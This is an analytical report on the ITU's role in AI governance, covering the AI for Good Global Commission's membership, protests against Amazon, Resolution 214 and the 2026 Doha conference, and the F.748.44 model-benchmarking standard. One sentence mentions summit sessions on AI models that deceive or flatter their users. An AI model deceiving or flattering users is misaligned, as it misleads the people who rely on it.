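During the week of the first meeting, more than 45 organisations and experts wrote to Bogdan-Martin about the membership, according to *Calling for meaningful civil society participation in the AI for Good* (2026) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists and many digital rights groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America.

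ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* welcomed the ITU's "continued leadership" on AI and described companies as indispensable. But its signatories objected that the ITU had defended the multistakeholder model, in which civil society and academics take part alongside governments and business, for two decades and had then apparently left both groups out. They asked for independent members within the Commission, a regular way for other groups to contribute, and an explanation of how it fits with the UN's other AI bodies. They also wanted to help set the priorities, because international bodies often consult civil society only after settling them.

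Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, gave Stokel-Walker (2026) a practical reason in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, saying that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from those harmed by AI. She also acknowledged that civil society was represented at the summit. The ITU was therefore fair to say in its publicity for the 2026 summit that civil society groups attend, but their attendance does not answer a complaint about the Commission.

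The AI for Good Global Commission first said on its website that it brought together leaders from "government, business, civil society, and international institutions". It later removed "civil society" from the sentence and added that new members "are set to join", bringing a wider range of "stakeholder perspectives". The new wording is more accurate. The change may be a response to the letter, but the Commission does not mention the letter on the page, name the new members or promise that any will come from civil society. The ITU does not appear to have published a reply.

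### The Broadband Commission

The ITU presents the new body as a successor to the Broadband Commission, which it set up with UNESCO in 2010 to promote internet access. Kagame also co-chaired that commission, with the Mexican telecoms billionaire Carlos Slim.

*Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (Munga, 2026) credits the earlier commission with more than 70 policy recommendations in 15 annual reports, and with helping to start Giga, an ITU and UNICEF project to connect schools. That commission ended in 2025 having missed several of its targets, including getting everyone online. About 2.2 billion people, a quarter of the world, still have no internet access, and only 36 per cent of people in Africa use the internet.

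The advisory body could not lay cables or set prices, so it doesn't deserve all the blame for this, or much credit for the billions who did get online. But it had targets that outsiders could check, which is how Munga can say that it missed them. The new Commission has not yet set any targets, and "trust" in AI will be much harder to measure than the number of people with an internet connection.

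Munga nevertheless sees an opportunity for African countries. Besides Kagame, the members include ministers from Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, a commissioner of the African Union and the head of MTN, an African mobile operator. This gives Africa more policymakers on the Commission than any other region, and they could agree on shared demands before its meetings.

### Protests in 2025 and 2026

Other critics object to particular companies taking part at all. On 8 July 2026, the day of the Commission's first meeting, activists interrupted a talk by Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer. The fullest account is from Common Dreams, a progressive American news site sympathetic to the protesters. Some protesters climbed on stage with a sign reading "No Tech for Apartheid", while others chanted "Drop Project Nimbus!" from the audience. Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract, signed in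 2021, under which Amazon and Google provide cloud services to the Israeli government and military.

One protester accused Amazon of helping Israel to track and kill Palestinians, and asked the organisers why they were giving its executives a stage. When security staff removed the protesters, he asked why they were putting him in a chokehold. A short AI-generated summary in OECD's *Protesters Target Amazon Over AI Support for Israeli Military Operations* (2026) also records the protest and the accusations, but does not test whether the accusations are true. Activists had also protested at the 2025 summit, after a UN expert on the Palestinian territories named Amazon and Google's parent company in a report on firms involved in Israel's conduct.

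A week later, the digital rights group Access Now held an hour-long counter-event, described in its *Not AI for Good*. It covered the "overhyped role of AI" in humanitarian work and the UN's partnerships with companies that also supply armed forces. Birhane and Luxembourg's ambassador for cybersecurity and digitalisation spoke, as did Giulio Coppi of Access Now. Coppi had told Stokel-Walker that the UN's separate governance meeting that month took the risks of AI seriously, while the summit "spent the week listening to what the industry say 'good' means".

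### AI-washing and the case for having companies there

In Birhane's version of the AI-washing charge, companies use AI for social good "as a shield". She told Goudarzi that they point to their work on rights and sustainability while selling technology that fuels war. The summit would be part of this only if it improved the companies' reputations and hid the less flattering side of their business.

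The ITU's sales material supports the first point, since it offered sponsors credibility. The evidence for the second is mixed. If Birhane's account is right, the organisers removed one slide about a company and tried to remove another, but she still criticised Microsoft and Google by name on the main stage. The 2026 programme also included criticism. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon’s CTO on how developers can ride the AI-powered coding wave*, reports sessions on AI models that deceive or flatter their users, and appeals from artists, led by Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, for technology companies to recognise what AI owes to creative work. The organisers seem comfortable with criticism of AI in general, but in 2025, at least, they were much less comfortable when a speaker linked named companies to a particular war.

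The case for inviting companies is that they control much of what the summit's projects need. Vogels, who spoke just before Birhane in 2025, warned of a "data divide" between people with good maps and those without, according to Digital Watch's *Using AI to tackle our planet's most urgent problems* (2025). Companies hold a lot of that data, as well as money and computers. Munga notes that Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity and that a planned $60 billion fund for AI on the continent has yet to start. She hopes the Commission's business members can help raise private investment, but warns that relying on the same few firms could deepen the concentration of power it is supposed to reduce.

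Companies also set many of the rules that users live under. Stokel-Walker reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said at the 2026 summit that binding global rules are essentially out of reach for now. That leaves national laws applied abroad and company policies that apply to users wherever they live. An AI forum that excluded those companies would have less effect on their policies.

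These are good reasons to invite companies, but they don't justify giving them 27 of 44 seats or editing a critic's slides. The signatories of the open letter could accept all these reasons and still ask for independent members, and the ITU would lose little by agreeing. It would lose much more if the UN met Birhane's demand to end its partnerships with companies linked to war crimes, including sponsors and some of the firms that its standards need. People who share her view of those companies will think that loss justified, however much data the companies donate.

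For everyone else, the best answer to the charge of AI-washing would be specific promises that outsiders can check. The Commission says it will seek "public-private commitments", which the ITU has some experience of collecting. The ITU's Partner2Connect coalition, which gathers pledges to bring people online, passed its $100 billion target in the week of the summit. At their first meeting, the commissioners called for "urgent action on trust, equitable access, and real-world AI solutions", according to the ITU. Its account of the meeting includes no pledge from any of the 27 companies.

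## Whether the ITU should lead on AI: Resolution 214 and the UN's other bodies

The AI for Good Global Commission only gives advice, but the ITU's staff need a mandate from member states for their own work on AI. Most of that mandate comes from Resolution 214, which the Plenipotentiary Conference adopted in Bucharest in 2022. At the next conference, in Doha in November 2026 (PP-26), the United States tried to narrow it.

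### What Resolution 214 allows

In *Resolution 214* (2022), the ITU's member states tell the agency to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) and to encourage the networks that AI needs. AI can make networks more efficient, for instance by predicting congestion, and a rural clinic needs a good connection to use an online AI service. Member states also require the agency's work to stay "within its mandate and core competencies".

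How much this limits the ITU depends on the meaning of "ICTs". A narrow reading covers networks and attached equipment, while a wide one could cover almost any software, including a chatbot. The ITU has long been widening its scope. In its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, dates the ITU's expansion from telecommunications into ICTs to the agency's 1998 conference.

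In one instruction that is not tied to networks, member states told the Secretary-General to keep working with other UN agencies on uses of AI for sustainable development, "such as through the AI for Good platform". The ITU has some mandate for the summit because its members approved the platform by name. Its mandate is weaker for the parts of the summit that deal with governance, regulation, ethics and human rights, because none of those terms appear in the resolution.

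The resolution also acknowledges that other organisations were already working on AI principles and standards, including UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture), the OECD and a joint committee of two other standards bodies, ISO and IEC. It credits the World Health Organization with work on e-health and the UN's food agency with work on e-agriculture. Member states asked the Secretary-General to look for chances to cooperate with such bodies, but did not settle who should lead when their work overlaps.

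Two of the ITU's other conferences have since added AI resolutions. The 2024 standardization assembly in New Delhi adopted Resolution 101. Australia, Canada and the United States had proposed a text, *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024), limited to AI "in support of telecommunications/ICT". The DNS Research Federation, which studies internet policy, concluded that the assembly had left the ITU well placed to set standards for new technologies, at the risk of duplicating work done elsewhere.

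The 2025 development conference in Baku adopted Resolution 91. Egypt proposed the conference's AI resolution, which calls for technical help and training, mainly for developing countries, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*.

### The American proposal

The United States helped write Resolution 214, which it later proposed changing. In 2022 it submitted a draft with Canada, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs*, which negotiators merged with a European one. Anthony Rutkowski, a telecoms consultant, describes this history in *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, which CircleID published a week before the Doha conference. He reports that the new American proposal would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns and prohibit ITU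 work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics.

"Superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, but in September 2026 an executive order told American federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Changing the name in an ITU text would mostly have caused confusion, because other countries' laws and the ITU's own standards use "artificial intelligence".

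The ban would have had much larger effects. The ITU's 2026 report to the Council describes several activities that the ban would apparently have covered. One is a training course in which participants draft five-year AI governance plans for their countries. The first session, in October 2025, drew people from 33 countries. The ITU also publishes guides for national regulators on AI rules, and it helped lead the drafting of a joint statement on children's rights and AI. The ban might also have applied to the summit's governance sessions.

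Eun-Ju Kim, who held senior posts at the ITU from 2000 to 2025, reports in a 2026 Korean press article, *전쟁과 AI 시대의 국제전기통신연합* ("The ITU in an age of war and AI"), that the US delegation opposed a larger ITU role in regulating and controlling AI. This matches the White House's stated position. According to Common Dreams, its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced in New Delhi earlier that year that "we totally reject global governance of AI", and argued that bureaucracy and centralised control would hold the technology back. A government with that view has some reason to object even to voluntary guidance, because countries with few AI specialists may copy it into law.

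Rutkowski wanted to keep the existing resolution, which he describes as a global consensus on the work under way and on members' expectations and concerns. There is also the practical objection that governance is hard to separate from technical work. The ITU's cybersecurity study group is writing standards on security threats and identity checks for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. These standards are engineering documents, but they also set out how companies ought to behave. Under a strict ban, staff would have had to guess which drafts they could support.

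### What other countries wanted

Five other proposals dealt with Resolution 214, and Rutkowski calls them all "modest". Four came from the African Telecommunications Union, the European group CEPT, the Arab states and Australia. China, India and Vietnam submitted the fifth together, despite poor relations between them.

Australia's proposal deals most directly with the summit. According to Kim, it asked for more transparency about AI for Good, sustainable finances and closer oversight by the Council. These changes would address some of the complaints about undisclosed costs and unmeasured results without first settling whether a telecoms agency should discuss ethics. The ITU would also find the proposal harder to dismiss because Australia had supported its work on AI standards.

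Separately from the dispute over wording, the Vatican's delegation called for AI that serves the human person and for fair access to satellite resources, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede defiende en la conferencia de la UIT en Doha* (2026).

### What the conference adopted

The conference ended on 27 November. Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the new and revised resolutions. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts that day, but only authorised users can open them, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Outsiders therefore cannot read the text on AI or check whether the American ban or the Australian request for oversight survived.

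The published summary, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026), lists the agreed priorities, which include "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", international AI standards for more efficient and resilient ICTs, and skills for developing countries. It uses "AI" rather than "super intelligence", and most of it is close to the 2022 wording. It does not mention governance, regulation or ethics as either permitted or forbidden work.

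Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reports that governments agreed to expand the ITU's work on AI. That may be right, but more work on network standards would count as an expansion even if the United States had also won limits on the ITU's ethics work. The most likely outcome is a compromise that keeps the link to telecommunications and avoids the disputed subjects, though only the agreed text could confirm this.

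The same conference re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General with 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Pham (2026), in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. She was the only candidate, according to Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, so member states could not use the ballot to choose a different AI policy. They also voted about two weeks before the conference ended. The US government welcomed the re-election of an American to the post while trying to restrict the AI work she directs.

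### Who does what at the UN

Several UN bodies work on AI, and none of them is in charge of the others.

| Body | Main work on AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| ITU | Technical standards, training and the summit | Its AI mandate is mostly tied to telecommunications |
| UNESCO | The 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and help for countries that want to apply it | The Recommendation is not binding |
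| UN human rights office | Advice and reports on how human rights law applies to AI, including to companies | It cannot punish a government or a company |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Yearly reports on the evidence, by 40 experts | It does not make policy |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Meetings where governments and others discuss how to govern AI | It does not make binding rules |

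UNESCO has the clearest claim to lead on ethics. In November 2021 its member states, then numbering 193, adopted a Recommendation on AI ethics. It sets out principles and policies for governments on subjects such as privacy, discrimination and human oversight, and it opposes using AI for mass surveillance or for scoring citizens' behaviour. ITU Recommendations, despite the shared name, are technical standards, which might specify how a camera compresses video, for example.

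The human rights office's advice starts from treaties that bind the states that have ratified them, so it has a firmer legal basis than a list of ethical principles. In May 2026, an Indian research centre and an international coalition on free expression and privacy (CCG and GNI, 2026) urged the organisers of the Global Dialogue to ground it in human rights law, arguing that a common legal framework lets people examine what governments and companies commit to.

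The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue together. The United States voted against approving the Panel, although two Americans sit on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*. Stokel-Walker reports that the Panel warned just before the 2026 summit that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act.

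There is no sign of an open quarrel between the ITU and UNESCO. They jointly coordinated the first Dialogue, held on 6 and 7 July 2026, and share the secretariat work for the Dialogue and the Panel with the UN's technology office. They also lead a working group on AI for more than 60 UN bodies. But their work overlaps. For example, both offer countries a way to assess how ready they are for AI. UNESCO's version puts more weight on law and ethics and the ITU's on technical preconditions, but a small ministry might reasonably question the need for both.

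The Dialogue also met directly before the summit, in the same convention centre. This saved delegates a second trip to Geneva but made it easier to confuse a forum the General Assembly had set up with an event that companies help fund.

### The case for the ITU

In its 2026 report to the Council, the ITU defends its AI programme by pointing out that member states approved the work in several resolutions, at the agency and elsewhere in the UN. This is a good answer to anyone who judges the programme by Resolution 214 alone. A separate ITU resolution on protecting children online supports the agency's part in the statement on children's rights, and its role in the Dialogue follows from a General Assembly decision. These mandates allow the ITU to take part, but they do not make it the natural leader on every subject.

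The ITU's best claim to lead on AI is its work on standards. It has long experience of getting rival governments and companies to agree on technical details. Companies that sell equipment in many countries would rather meet one shared standard than a different one in each. The ITU also works with the other main standards bodies, and together they have built a database of more than 800 AI standards and technical publications. With ISO and IEC, it developed JPEG AI, a method of compressing images.

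Another advantage of the ITU is that its members include both the United States and China. The United States has stayed active there even while rejecting global AI governance, but it has announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. An AI rule that UNESCO drafts after that may be better on ethics, but the United States, which has the leading AI companies, will not have had a vote on it.

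The ITU's case is also stronger because the alternatives are weak. Its deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, admitted that binding global rules are out of reach for now. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told the 2026 summit that agreement among all the UN's members was "almost impossible". Bilel Jamoussi, a senior official in the ITU's standards bureau, argued that technical standards are therefore the most practical place to begin. If he is right, the ITU, which can produce voluntary standards, is more useful than a body that has to wait for a treaty.

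### The case against

The ITU has much less expertise in ethics and human rights. Engineers can measure whether two networks exchange data correctly, but they have no special authority to decide when a police force may use facial recognition. UNESCO and the UN human rights office have worked on such questions for years.

The people affected by those decisions also have little say at the ITU. At the Plenipotentiary Conference, everyone except governments attends as an observer, with few chances to speak. At the 2022 conference, states rejected attempts to open discussions of internet policy to more participants, according to Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*. A rights group can join the study groups, as companies do, but it is less likely to have engineers who can spend several years attending meetings.

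Kim also criticises the ITU's management, citing figures from the UN's Joint Inspection Unit. By January 2026 the ITU had carried out only 40.3 per cent of the inspectors' recommendations it had accepted, against an average of 81.2 per cent, and it ranked last of 28 organisations. This rate doesn't measure the quality of the ITU's engineers, but it is a poor record for an agency that wants to help governments oversee AI.

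Kim wants the ITU to put its core tasks first: radio spectrum and satellites, standards that let systems work together, and help for developing countries. She groups AI for Good with the ITU's publicity projects, and wants the Council to check what each costs, what it achieves and how it relates to the core tasks. The Internet Society supports ITU studies of AI if they stay within the agency's technical remit and do not duplicate the work of others. Both want a smaller role for the ITU, but neither argues that UNESCO should take over.

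It seems sensible for the ITU to lead on AI in networks, and for UNESCO and the human rights office to lead on ethics and rights. The split is hard to apply where a technical standard involves decisions about both areas.

### When a technical standard becomes governance

In March 2025, the ITU adopted Recommendation F.748.44, which its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. A benchmark is a set of tasks with rules for scoring the results. At the 2026 summit, an international initiative began turning the standard into a working test system, which its supporters describe as public infrastructure for the whole world.

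The standard is voluntary, but it could become binding in stages. A health ministry might buy only chatbots that pass the test, and other ministries might copy it. A parliament might then write the test into law. World Trade Organization rules encourage this, because they require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. Companies' products would then have to pass the test to be sold, even though no treaty had been signed.

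Whoever chooses the tasks would then have considerable power. Most people would agree that a safe model should not help someone build a bomb, but they would disagree about whether it should refuse to discuss a banned political party. A benchmark could reward either answer, and its scoring rule could hide that choice. Nothing in Stokel-Walker's account suggests that F.748.44 does this.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed research institute, leads the testing initiative. The ITU also launched two focus groups that week, temporary groups like its earlier ones on 5G and health. One deals with embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. It has Chinese leaders and will next meet in Hangzhou. The other deals with how to verify the identity of AI agents, so that a bank, for instance, could tell whose agent was requesting a payment.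 Its backers are more varied and include Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the governments of France and South Korea.

American conservatives have worried about China's influence at the ITU for years. The Heritage Foundation's *Countering China’s Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union*, published at the end of the Chinese engineer Houlin Zhao's time as Secretary-General, accuses China of flooding the study groups with proposals to make its own standards global and win business for its companies. The rivalry has continued under his American successor. In 2025 the Council chose Shanghai to host the ITU's next big radio conference, passing over an American proposal, according to the consultancy Access Partnership.

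Still, Chinese experts broke no rule by volunteering to lead. Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American chipmaker Broadcom and chairs the ITU's cybersecurity study group, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while the Chinese "have planned it, they have organized themselves". American companies could send more engineers, and their government could help them.

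The American proposal would have done little about this. A ban on governance work might have ended the training course for officials, but the supporters of F.748.44 could have carried on by correctly describing their benchmark as a technical standard.
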